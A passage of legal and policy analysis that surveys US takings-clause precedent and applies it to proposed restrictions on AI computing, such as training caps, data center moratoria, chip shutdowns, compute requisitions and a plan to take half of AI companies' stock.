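The Supreme Court treated the two lots as one property and found no taking. It considered how state law divided the land, the land's physical features, and whether the restricted lot added value to the other. An owner cannot choose the smallest possible unit of property to make the loss look total, nor can a state define the unit artificially. The Court has said much less about how to group movable goods. The grouping matters because a regulation that makes one machine worthless might cost a company with thousands of others very little.

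The Court treats time in a similar way. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), planners had banned almost all building on some land near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they wrote new rules. The owners argued that this was a total taking for that period. The Court disagreed, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended, and said that judges should apply the *Penn Central* test in such cases. It suggested that they should be especially skeptical of bans that last more than a year. The Court's reasoning about recovered value applies less well to equipment that becomes obsolete in a few years.

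The government has to pay for a physical taking even if it is temporary, such as occupying a building for a month. If a court finds that a regulation amounted to a taking, the government can repeal it but still owes compensation for the time it was in force.

### Wartime control of production

The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate at well below the market price. In 1917, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the following year and told the steelmaker not to deliver to Omnia. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court agreed that the contract was property but denied compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and Omnia's loss was only a consequence. Justice Sutherland wrote that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." If the government had owed money for every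 contract its war orders disrupted, the claims would have had no obvious limit.

In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the Court required compensation on facts similar to Omnia's. The company had a right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls to run its mill. During the First World War, the government requisitioned all the electricity the power company could produce, and the mill's water was used to generate it, leaving the mill idle for much of 1918. Justice Holmes found it hard to see what more the government could have done to take the water. Omnia had only a steelmaker's promise to deliver, whereas International Paper had a right to the water itself, which the government redirected to its own purposes.

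When the government takes over a whole business, it may owe more than rent. The Army ran the Kimball Laundry in Omaha from 1942 to 1946 to wash soldiers' clothes, and the company had no other plant where it could serve its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that compensation had to include any lost value of the laundry's delivery routes and customer relationships. An owner normally gets nothing for such losses because he can move the business elsewhere. Kimball could not move its business, and the Army had in effect taken it over along with the building.

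The gold mine case is the hardest wartime decision to reconcile with the others. On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, allowing only the work needed to keep them safe and accessible. Owners who kept mining risked fines and prison, according to the Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956). Officials hoped miners and equipment would move to more urgent work, such as copper mining.

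The Court of Claims ruled for the owners. It drew on an earlier case in which it had found a taking when a wartime order froze owners' stocks of silk until the government was ready to requisition them. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government had never occupied or used the mines or their equipment. Justice Burton added that temporary economic restrictions were minor compared with the loss of life and freedom that people suffer in war without compensation. Justice Harlan dissented, seeing little difference for the owners between this order and a seizure.

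Harlan's point has force, since a closed mine earns its owner nothing whether or not soldiers are inside. But the silk comparison helped the owners less than it seemed to, because the government froze the silk in order to acquire it and never wanted the gold mines. Chief Judge Jones, dissenting in the Court of Claims, noted another difficulty. He thought the statute had not authorized the board to close mines, but that separate limits on the mines' use of critical materials would have closed them anyway. He considered those limits valid under the wartime allocation power, a forerunner of the one in the Defense Production Act.

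In both peacetime and wartime, whether the government owes compensation depends more on whether it takes physical control of property than on whether it calls the situation an emergency. When the government seized coal mines during the Second World War to prevent strikes, it had to compensate a mine owner. But in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), oil companies got nothing for terminals that the Army destroyed in Manila as Japanese troops approached. Marien reads these cases as requiring the government to pay for a physical taking unless there was imminent danger, usually near the fighting.

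### Bans on goods and foreign trade

The Supreme Court has long been reluctant to make the government pay for trade restrictions. In one of the nineteenth-century *Legal Tender Cases*, it warned that if every loss from a law required compensation, Congress could not change a tariff or impose an embargo. That case was about paper money, and the Court has since accepted that some regulations are takings, so the warning does not give the government complete immunity from takings claims. Marien notes that challengers to export bans have mostly relied on free speech and due process, so courts have decided few takings claims against such bans.

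*Chang v. United States* (1988) is one of the few modern cases on sanctions. President Reagan had barred Americans from working on projects in Libya, and engineers who lost their jobs there asked for compensation. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most of these claims against the United States, ruled against them. As in *Omnia*, the government had disrupted their contracts without taking them over, and the engineers should have foreseen that relations with Libya could lead to sanctions.

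The government can also ban domestic sales of property without owing compensation. Federal rules prohibited the sale of eagle feathers and other parts of protected birds, even from birds killed legally before the protection began. Traders in Native American artifacts sued because they could no longer sell their stock. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking. The traders could still keep their artifacts, give them away, leave them to their heirs or charge people to see them. The Court reasoned that the traders had lost one "strand" in a bundle of rights, and it considered lost future profits a weak basis for a claim.

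*Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993) concerned permits that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) had given a company to import semiautomatic rifles from Yugoslavia. ATF withdrew the permits in 1989 after deciding that the rifles were not suitable for sport. The Federal Circuit held that the company still owned its rifles and had lost only the chance to sell them in the United States. That chance was not part of owning the rifles, because it came from the permits, in a business that the government had long controlled.

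In the bump stock cases, the owners could not even keep their property. A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In December 2018, ATF classified bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Federal Circuit denied compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). Federal law had banned new machine guns for private owners since 1986 and let ATF interpret the ban, so the court reasoned that people had bought their bump stocks subject to the risk that ATF would decide the ban covered them. Another appeals court had rejected a challenge to Maryland's bump stock ban in 2020, holding that Maryland had not taken the devices for itself and that the *Lucas* rule does not apply to personal property.

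*McCutchen* is now a less secure precedent. The judges assumed that ATF's rule was valid, but the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks are not machine guns. If the 1986 law never covered bump stocks, it is harder to argue that the law limited the property rights their owners had bought.

### Why forbidding usually costs less than taking over

| Case | What the government did | Who used the property afterwards | Compensation |
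|---|---|---|---|
| *International Paper* | Diverted a mill's water | A power company, for the government | Yes |
| *Kimball Laundry* | Ran a laundry | The Army | Yes |
| *Omnia* | Requisitioned a supplier's steel | Nobody used Omnia's contract | No |
| *Central Eureka* | Closed gold mines | Nobody | No |
| *Allard* | Banned sales of artifacts | The owners, except for selling | No |
| *Mitchell Arms* | Withdrew import permits | The importer, outside the US market | No |
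| *McCutchen* | Ordered owners to destroy or surrender devices | Nobody | No |

In the cases that owners won, the government got something it would otherwise have had to buy. If the Army could use a laundry for free, one company would be paying for a service to the whole country. A ban gives the government nothing comparable to use, and it usually applies to everyone who owns the same kind of thing. Compensating every owner who loses money when the law changes would also be very expensive.

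Still, a ban and a seizure can cost the owner the same amount. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Horne* that limiting how many raisins a grower may produce could hurt the grower as much as taking the raisins, but it said that under the Constitution, the means the government chooses matter as well as the result.

Scholars disagree about when the government should compensate owners. In a 1964 article, Joseph Sax argued that it should pay when it acquires resources for its own operations, but not when it settles conflicts between private owners. The gold mines are a difficult case under his view because the board shut them to free up labor and equipment for the government's own war effort. Richard Epstein later argued for much broader compensation. He considers a restriction on use a partial taking and would require payment unless the restriction stops the owner from wronging others or gives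 the owner a benefit of equal value.

Davidson and Mulvaney question the assumption that clear rules help owners and flexible tests help the government. They accept that the government loses more often when a court applies a rule like the one in *Loretto*. But courts also use clear rules against owners, as when they reject claims over nuisances or wartime destruction without weighing the losses. The Supreme Court has increasingly preferred clear rules, and Davidson and Mulvaney think it could plausibly abandon the *Penn Central* test. The effect on the cost of bans would depend on whether the Court put them under a rule that requires compensation or one that excludes it.

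Marien would keep the test and have courts consider national security as part of the expectations factor. Courts would ask whether the government had pursued similar aims before, and whether the particular business should have expected the means the government used. A company dealing with a rival country would often lose, even if a ban wiped out its whole investment. This approach fits cases such as *Mitchell Arms* and *Chang* fairly well, but it lets the government reduce what it owes by regulating more often. It also works better for foreign trade, where embargoes are an old risk, than for a new restriction on what Americans do with goods they already own.

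### Compensation and injunctions

An owner who wants more than $10,000 from the federal government generally has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act. A judge decides the case without a jury, and the owner has six years to file. Compensation is usually the property's market value when the government took it, plus interest for the delay. It does not normally cover lost business. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court denied compensation for a business that its owners lost when the government took their land.

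An owner usually cannot get an injunction against a lawful taking, because courts consider the right to payment enough. Monsanto asked the courts to stop the EPA from disclosing its data, and the Supreme Court told it to seek compensation instead. But a court can stop officials who lack authority or violate another part of the Constitution, as the Supreme Court did in the steel seizure case, *Youngstown*.

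A separate statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the owner already has a suit against the government pending in another court over essentially the same facts. A company that first asks a district court to block a rule may therefore have to finish that case before it can seek compensation, and the six-year limit for filing the compensation claim keeps running in the meantime.

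### When officials exceed their authority

*Youngstown* also left it unclear whether owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure. An owner might spend a year getting an illegal order cancelled and receive nothing for that year. The Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024) partly closed this gap in owners' protection.

In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting many tenants who had not paid rent, to slow the spread of COVID-19. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, finding the challengers "virtually certain" to show that the CDC had exceeded its powers. Landlords had sued for compensation that July. The government replied that because the order was unauthorized, it could not be a taking by the United States.

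Writing for a 2-to-1 majority, Judge Prost rejected that defense. She wrote that an act can be "authorized" under takings law even if it is unlawful. The government is responsible if officials were acting within the normal scope of their duties, for example by carrying out a statute in good faith, even if they misread it. She relied partly on an 1888 case about a dam, in which Congress had authorized the Secretary of War to take the land marked on a survey. The Supreme Court held that the government also had to pay for land he needed outside the survey.

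There is an exception for acts that Congress has clearly forbidden. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), an agency rented a building without its basement but used the basement anyway. Congress had set a firm limit on the rent, so the owners could not recover more. Allowing them to do so would have let officials spend money that Congress had refused to provide. The Federal Circuit found no such prohibition in *Darby*. Congress had extended the eviction ban for a month, and the government's months of defending it in court had made it harder for landlords to end it.

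Judge Dyk dissented, and he repeated his objections when the full court declined to rehear the case. In the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), he cited more than a century of Supreme Court decisions that he read as requiring actual authority from Congress. He also argued that the majority had borrowed a standard from tort law while ignoring the limits Congress placed on tort suits against the government. Judge Chen thought the majority had read the precedents better but called Dyk's reading reasonable, and he asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. The government let its deadline for seeking Supreme Court review pass on November 3, 2025, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025).

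The majority's view seems fairer to owners, who have to obey an order before a court rules on it and can rarely predict whether it will be upheld. Dyk's best point is that Congress controls federal spending, and an agency's honest mistake can now create a very large bill. By August 2026, Multifamily Dive reported, the case included 2,633 claims and the two sides were discussing a settlement. Landlords had earlier asked for $26 billion, but one of their lawyers expected about $1 billion. One Texas owner told Fortune (2026) that the ban had cost him and his investors more than $1 million.

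*Darby* reversed the dismissal of the landlords' suit without deciding whether they were owed that money. It held that they had described a physical taking because the order, like the rule in *Cedar Point*, made them let people stay on their property. Courts disagree about whether this kind of restriction is a physical taking. In *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), the Supreme Court held that rent control was not one, because the owners had invited their tenants in. In 2026, a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a similar suit over state and city eviction bans, reasoning that rules for landlords and tenants are generally not physical takings (Law360). The Supreme Court has declined to resolve the conflict, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted after the Court turned away another landlords' case.

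*Darby* partly offsets ECRA's limits on judicial review for companies that BIS regulates. To have a BIS order set aside as beyond the agency's statutory powers, a company must show that BIS violated a clear and mandatory prohibition. A company that fails to show this may still be able to claim compensation under *Darby*, because that claim is stronger if officials misread their powers in good faith and broke no explicit ban. The claim is available only if the order took the company's property and did not merely restrict what the company could do with it.

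## Which restrictions on computing would require compensation

No court appears to have decided a takings claim over advanced chips, so any prediction has to be based on cases about land, steel, gold mines and guns. Those cases suggest that the government could forbid many uses of computing power without paying, but would usually have to pay for computing power it took for itself. The table ranks six measures from the weakest claim for compensation to the strongest, assuming that Congress has clearly authorized each one.

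| Measure | What the owner keeps | Closest precedent | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an export license | The chips and all other buyers | *Mitchell Arms* | Very weak |
| Capping training runs | The chips and most of their uses | *Penn Central* | Weak |
| Halting new data centers | The land and any existing buildings | *Tahoe-Sierra* | Weak for empty land, better for half-built projects |
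| Switching off existing chips | Idle chips | *Central Eureka* | Uncertain |
| Requiring free computing time | The rest of the chips' time | *International Paper* | Strong |
| Seizing chips or shares | Whatever the government leaves | *Horne* | Very strong for chips, strong for shares |

### Refusing an export license

An exporter that fails to get a license still owns its chips and can sell them wherever the rules allow. The importer in *Mitchell Arms* lost its claim for compensation even though the government had granted it permits and then withdrawn them. A company that never had a license has a weaker claim.

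A claim for compensation would be most sympathetic for a chip with only one market. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and after BIS began requiring a license for it in April 2025, the company recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and supply commitments it no longer needed. But BIS had already extended its rules in 2023 to the H800, another chip for the Chinese market, so Nvidia would struggle to argue that the risk was unexpected. Marien argues that any American company doing business abroad should expect regulation as severe as a total ban.

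### Capping the size of training runs

In a hypothetical example, a firm owns 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. Congress then bars training runs above 10^26 operations. The firm can still use its chips to run models for customers, but other developers do the same, and the resale price of chips falls by 30 percent.

Loss = $3 billion − $2.1 billion = $900 million

Courts pay more attention to the share lost than to the number of dollars, and owners have lost cases over much larger shares.

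| Case | Restriction | Share lost | Same share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) | Ban on making bricks in part of Los Angeles | 92.5% | $2.775 billion |
| *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926) | Zoning that kept industry off a site | 75% | $2.25 billion |
| *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) | Delay in leaving a federal housing program | 18% | $540 million |
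| Hypothetical training cap | Ban on runs above 10^26 operations | 30% | $900 million |

The first two cases are old, and *Euclid* challenged zoning itself rather than seeking compensation, but the Supreme Court cited both figures in a takings case in 1993. In *CCA Associates*, the Federal Circuit said it knew of no taking in which the property had lost less than half its value. Given these cases, a 30 percent loss would almost certainly be too small to require compensation.

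The firm might try to make its loss look larger by measuring it against a smaller piece of property. If it also owned $400 million of networking equipment that only very large training runs need, the cap could make that equipment worthless. A judge who followed *Murr* would probably group the equipment with the chips it connects. The loss would then be $1.3 billion out of $3.4 billion, or 38 percent.

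The firm has a better argument about its expectations. Nobody has needed a federal license to run chips in the United States, so the buyer of a domestic cluster did not take the same known risk as an arms importer. The government could cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but that order only required reports.

The industry's statements might be better evidence of notice. The findings in the U.S. Senate's pending *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote several AI executives on the need for regulation or a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman called in 2023 for coordination among leading developers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2026 that he would favor trying to slow down if other countries did too. A firm whose chief executive has asked for limits will find it harder to argue in court that they came as a surprise. But a firm that asks for coordinated rules does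 not necessarily expect to bear their cost alone, and an ordinary cloud company made no such request.

### Halting new data centers

Most disputes so far concern buildings. On November 3, 2026, voters favored restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) describes how, in 2026, New York suspended permits for the biggest projects for a year and Texas paused new grid connections for data centers pending an audit.

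*RCM Hill v. Hill County* is an example of a takings claim against such a measure. RCM Hill, a developer, signed contracts to buy more than 800 acres of Texas farmland for a 1,235-megawatt data center. On May 12, 2026, the county commissioners voted 3 to 2 to halt data center construction for up to a year. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff’s Original Complaint* (2026), filed two weeks later, argued that the county had taken its property, either because the ban left the property with no economic use or because the ban was a taking under the *Penn Central* test.

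RCM Hill had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land that the county mostly appraised at $7,100 an acre. Without a data center, RCM Hill would be paying more than $80 million for farmland worth about $6 million, so it valued its contract rights at "less than zero". One weakness in this argument is that the high price reflected a hoped-for data center, while the land kept its value as a farm. RCM Hill also did not yet own the land, and it had spent nearly $1 million on a project for which it sought $100 million.

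RCM Hill's argument about expectations was stronger than most developers'. The county judge, who heads the commissioners, had confirmed in a letter that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permit. RCM Hill had relied on that letter to qualify for a one-time study by the Texas grid operator, which would determine how much power the project could get and when. The company had until July 10 to confirm that it needed no further discretionary approvals, but the moratorium prevented it from doing so. In its complaint, it estimated that missing the study would delay the project's power by roughly two years. The Court in *Tahoe-Sierra* assumed that land recovers its value when a ban ends, but lifting a moratorium does not restore a developer's lost place in line for electricity.

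No court ruled on these questions. The commissioners repealed the moratorium on June 4 and replaced it with a checklist for developers (Goldenstein, 2026). RCM Hill withdrew its suit in July, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward its legal fees, KXXV reported. That was 0.1 percent of what the company had demanded. *Machines Fight Back* (K&L Gates, 2026) had suggested that the company's best argument might concern county authority rather than takings, because Texas counties have only the powers that state law gives them. The county judge had called the moratorium "illegal" during the vote.

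The settlement is therefore weak evidence of what a valid moratorium would cost, but it shows why developers sue. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News that such suits are fairly cheap for developers to bring and expensive for local governments to defend (*Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim*, 2026).

Prologis, a real estate company, has a better claim than RCM Hill because it had approved plans and a partly built data center, while RCM Hill had a letter and a contract. Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district, and Prologis began a 250-megawatt project there. In November 2026, about 80 percent of voters approved a charter amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts. Prologis sued the city on November 12. Giella quotes the company describing the project as "vested, permitted and substantially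 constructed". Ohio law has long protected developers who spend heavily in reliance on a valid permit.

A developer also has to say clearly what property it has lost. DC BLOX sued Nashville over a moratorium that stopped a data center next to the city zoo, mainly on due process and equal protection grounds. A federal court dismissed most of the suit in October, Akers reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, the judge found that the company was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed. The dismissal was without prejudice, so DC BLOX may refile.

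The national moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would go much further than any of these local bans. It covers sites used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and sites above 20 megawatts that have certain high-density power or cooling equipment. Construction or upgrading could not "commence or proceed" until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the effects of data centers, and expressly ended the ban. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez call this a reasonable pause to protect humanity. The bill has no end date and no provision for compensation, but owners could still sue under the Tucker Act.

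Owners of empty land would probably lose such a suit, since they could still farm it, sell it or build something else. The government could also argue that many planned data centers are speculative. Depp, who opposes moratoria, notes that only 28 of 377 companies answered a Texas survey asking for details of their plans. A company with a half-finished building would have a much stronger case, particularly if the ban lasted more than a year.

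The bill would also create an unusual problem for chips that a company had bought but not installed. Existing data centers could keep running, but adding the chips might count as an upgrade. Another section would bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. The company could still sell the chips to smaller users at home, but the price might be very low if many other companies were selling too.

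### Ordering existing chips switched off

If the government shuts the chips down, it can no longer argue that they can still earn money, which was its best defense of the training cap. The hypothetical firm again owns chips that cost $3 billion and have a useful life of five years. Congress orders all of them switched off for two years.

The loss depends on the chips' age and on how their earnings change over time. If a new chip would earn the same amount every year, leaving it idle for the first two years loses 40 percent of its lifetime earnings. More realistically, earnings fall as better chips arrive, and if they fall by 30 percent a year, the loss is 61 percent. The table ignores interest and scrap value.

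| Age when the shutdown begins | Value left, level earnings | Share lost | Value left, falling earnings | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $3 billion | 40% | $3 billion | 61% |
| Two years | $1.8 billion | 67% | $1.16 billion | 78% |
| Three years | $1.2 billion | 100% | $0.63 billion | 100% |

For chips that are already three years old, a two-year shutdown is permanent in everything but name.

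The Supreme Court's reasoning about temporary bans on land use applies poorly to chips. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, it told judges to consider a property's whole life, including the years after a ban ends. The 32-month ban in that case was short compared with the life of land, which lasts indefinitely, but a two-year ban would cover a large part of a chip's life, and the value lost in that time would never return. Even under the Court's method, a chip owner could show a very large loss. Such a loss would not guarantee compensation, because judges would still apply the *Penn Central* test, and courts in older cases denied compensation to owners whose property lost 75 percent or more of its value.

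The government would rely on *Central Eureka*, in which the owners of closed gold mines received no compensation. But the gold stayed in the ground, and the owners could mine it after the war. The government could also argue that the firm can still sell its chips elsewhere. If a buyer in Canada may purchase them for 70 percent of their value, a judge should measure the firm's loss at 30 percent, regardless of what the chips would have earned at home. The government could not make this argument if the order also blocked exports.

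Public danger is probably the government's strongest argument against paying compensation. Marien traces what scholars call the contraband exception to nineteenth-century cases such as *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), in which a brewer demanded compensation after Kansas banned beer. The Supreme Court held that it is not a taking to ban uses of property that valid legislation declares harmful to health, morals or safety. In *Reinman v. City of Little Rock* (1915), it added that a city may ban a business in a particular place even if the business is not a nuisance everywhere. If officials had good evidence that a computing cluster was running an AI system that attacked hospitals, a court would be very unlikely to require compensation for shutting the cluster down.

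The argument that an order prevents harm becomes weaker as the order becomes broader. Most chips do harmless work, such as checking bank transactions for fraud, and a bank would object that its chips endangered nobody. In *Lucas*, the Court warned that a legislature can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm, so a claim of danger could not by itself defeat compensation for a total loss of land. That part of *Lucas* does not bind courts in cases about movable goods, but a judge might find it persuasive. The government would probably not owe compensation for a short emergency shutdown. A two-year shutdown of every chip in the country, combined with an export ban, would be a close case, and the owners of older chips would have the best chance of winning.

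The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets AI systems rather than hardware. In their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a ban on superintelligent AI, a pause in advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and supervised destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who tried to evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary doesn't mention chips or compensation. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors say the aim is to stop machines that humans cannot control.

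Destroying a model need not harm the chips that run it, since the owner can delete the weights and load other software. The developer would lose the money it spent on training, and the contraband exception would apply most strongly to its claim, because Congress would have specifically outlawed the thing destroyed. The effect on chips depends on how officials apply the ban's definition, which covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. If models already on the market met that definition, the ban would also stop companies from offering them to users. That business preserved 70 percent of the chips' value under the hypothetical training cap.

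### Requiring computing time for the government

Congress might instead leave the chips running but require every large owner to give the government a tenth of its computing time for free. For the hypothetical firm, that would be like lending the government 10,000 of its 100,000 chips. If the chips earn the same amount every year, the contribution would be worth $60 million a year, or $300 million over the chips' life.

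This loss is a third of what the firm lost under the training cap, but the claim is much stronger because the government is using the property itself. Like the raisin growers in *Horne*, the firm would not have to show that its loss was large compared with its remaining income.

In *International Paper*, the government had to pay for the mill's water even though it never occupied the mill. A judge could see computing time the same way, as what makes the chips worth owning. The case is a good reply if the government argues that no official enters the data center and the firm keeps every chip, or that the contribution is a service, not property.

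Whether the government owes compensation also depends on why it uses the chips. *Cedar Point* allows reasonable inspections as a condition of a license, so officials who briefly used a developer's chips to test the developer's own model for dangers would have a good defense. Their defense would be much weaker if they used the same chips to forecast the weather.

The Defense Production Act already lets the government get computing time by placing a priority order and paying for it, which leaves the owner with little to claim. Customers who lose their place in line would probably receive no compensation, like the buyer in *Omnia*.

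### Seizing chips

The government would have to pay for chips it seized in almost any circumstances other than battlefield destruction or forfeiture for a crime, so the dispute would be about the price. If the training cap had already reduced the chips' market value from $3 billion to $2.1 billion, the government would base its offer on the lower figure. The firm would answer that officials had imposed the cap to make the seizure cheaper. Courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the project for which the government is taking the property. The cap would therefore probably not save the government money if the same statute imposed it and authorized the seizure, but it might if Congress had adopted it years earlier for other reasons.

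### Taking half of an AI company's stock

Sanders has also proposed public ownership. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth AI produces because generations of writers, artists, scientists and programmers created the material it depends on, and developers used that material without permission or payment. Supporters can add that a few companies will otherwise control a technology that affects everyone, and that shares give the public a say as well as an income.

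The law professor Ilya Somin thinks Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of AI companies is obviously a taking. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that stock is private property and that taking half of it is a taking, just as taking half a house would be. He rejects the word "tax" because Sanders wants control of the companies as well as a share of their income. If a label were enough, he argues, Congress could take someone's home and call it a tax payable in land.

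The government has a stronger argument than Somin allows. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court said it was "beyond dispute" that taxes are not takings, and Congress has very broad power to decide what to tax. The government could also argue that it would not take anyone's existing shares, because a company with 100 million shares would issue 100 million new ones to give the government half. But if the company was worth $100 billion, the existing shareholders' stake would fall to $50 billion, and a court would probably consider that loss.

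Somin seems more likely than not to be right about a law that requires companies to hand over voting shares, with no option to pay in cash. An ordinary tax lets the owner decide how to raise the money, but this law would specify the property to be handed over, and it would apply to only one industry. A cash tax on AI companies' profits, with the proceeds invested for the public, would avoid most of the takings problem but give the government no votes. A cash tax on the value of shares could face a separate objection, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population.

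The argument about collective knowledge is a reason for Congress to tax AI companies, but it would not reduce the compensation for a taking. Courts base compensation on what the owner lost, not on whether it deserved its success. Somin adds that writers can sue developers who used their work illegally for damages, and that giving the government shares would not compensate those writers.

He concedes that the government might get stock less directly, through the kind of pressure and subsidies that preceded its purchase of a tenth of Intel. He thinks those methods are also open to legal objections but are less clearly unconstitutional.

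### Disclosing trade secrets

A reporting rule can take property, even if the government seizes no chips, by making a company publish its trade secrets. Under *Monsanto*, trade secrets are property, and publication destroys them. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI developers depend heavily on trade secrets because model weights come from a mathematical process and lack the human author that copyright requires, and because much of a developer's advantage lies in know-how that it cannot patent. Even limited disclosures can help outsiders, for example by showing them where to plant misleading data that a developer will later collect.

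xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a state law that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. An appeal was pending in June 2026.

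More detailed rules would be riskier. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets. Even there, the two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was a taking. One thought it was automatically a taking because publication completely destroyed the property. The other thought that rule applied only to land, but found a taking under *Penn Central*.

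Requiring a company to tell BIS confidentially how many chips it owns would rarely require compensation, because the information stays secret. Publishing how a developer divides its computing power between experiments, training and serving users might require it. Following *Monsanto*, Congress could weaken a company's later claim for compensation by never promising to keep the information secret. Musser notes that scholars disagree about how far this works. Some say the government cannot make a company give up its property rights in exchange for permission to operate.

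### How a statute could reduce the bill

Congress could write a claims process into the law. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system that required pesticide companies to arbitrate the value of their data before going to court. Massachusetts had no way to compensate tobacco companies, and its whole statute was struck down. Musser therefore recommends a process like the one in *Monsanto*, which makes a court less likely to strike down the law or change the arbitrator's figure. Congress still could not set the price itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893) that judges decide what compensation is just.

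A buyback could settle many claims before anyone sues. The government would offer the market price for restricted chips, and owners who accepted would give up their right to claim more. This would work best for a narrow category, such as chips in a few very large training clusters. Judging by Nvidia's data center revenue, buying every advanced chip in the country could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress would have to exclude chips that people bought after it announced the offer.

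Exemptions would reduce the compensation the government owes. A moratorium could spare projects that already have permits and have done substantial construction, which would remove claims like Prologis's. A shutdown could let owners sell their chips abroad or apply for permission to keep running harmless work.

Delaying a ban would probably save the government the most money. If Congress ordered the hypothetical firm to switch off its new chips permanently and at once, the firm could claim up to $3 billion. With three years' notice, the chips would be worth only $1.2 billion on the shutdown date if their earnings were level, or about $630 million if earnings fell by 30 percent a year. With five years' notice, they would be worth nothing, and anyone who bought chips in the meantime would have known about the ban. But developers could spend those years training the models that Congress wanted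 to prevent. If Congress thought the danger too urgent for a long phase-in, it would have to pay more or persuade a court that it owed nothing because of the danger.
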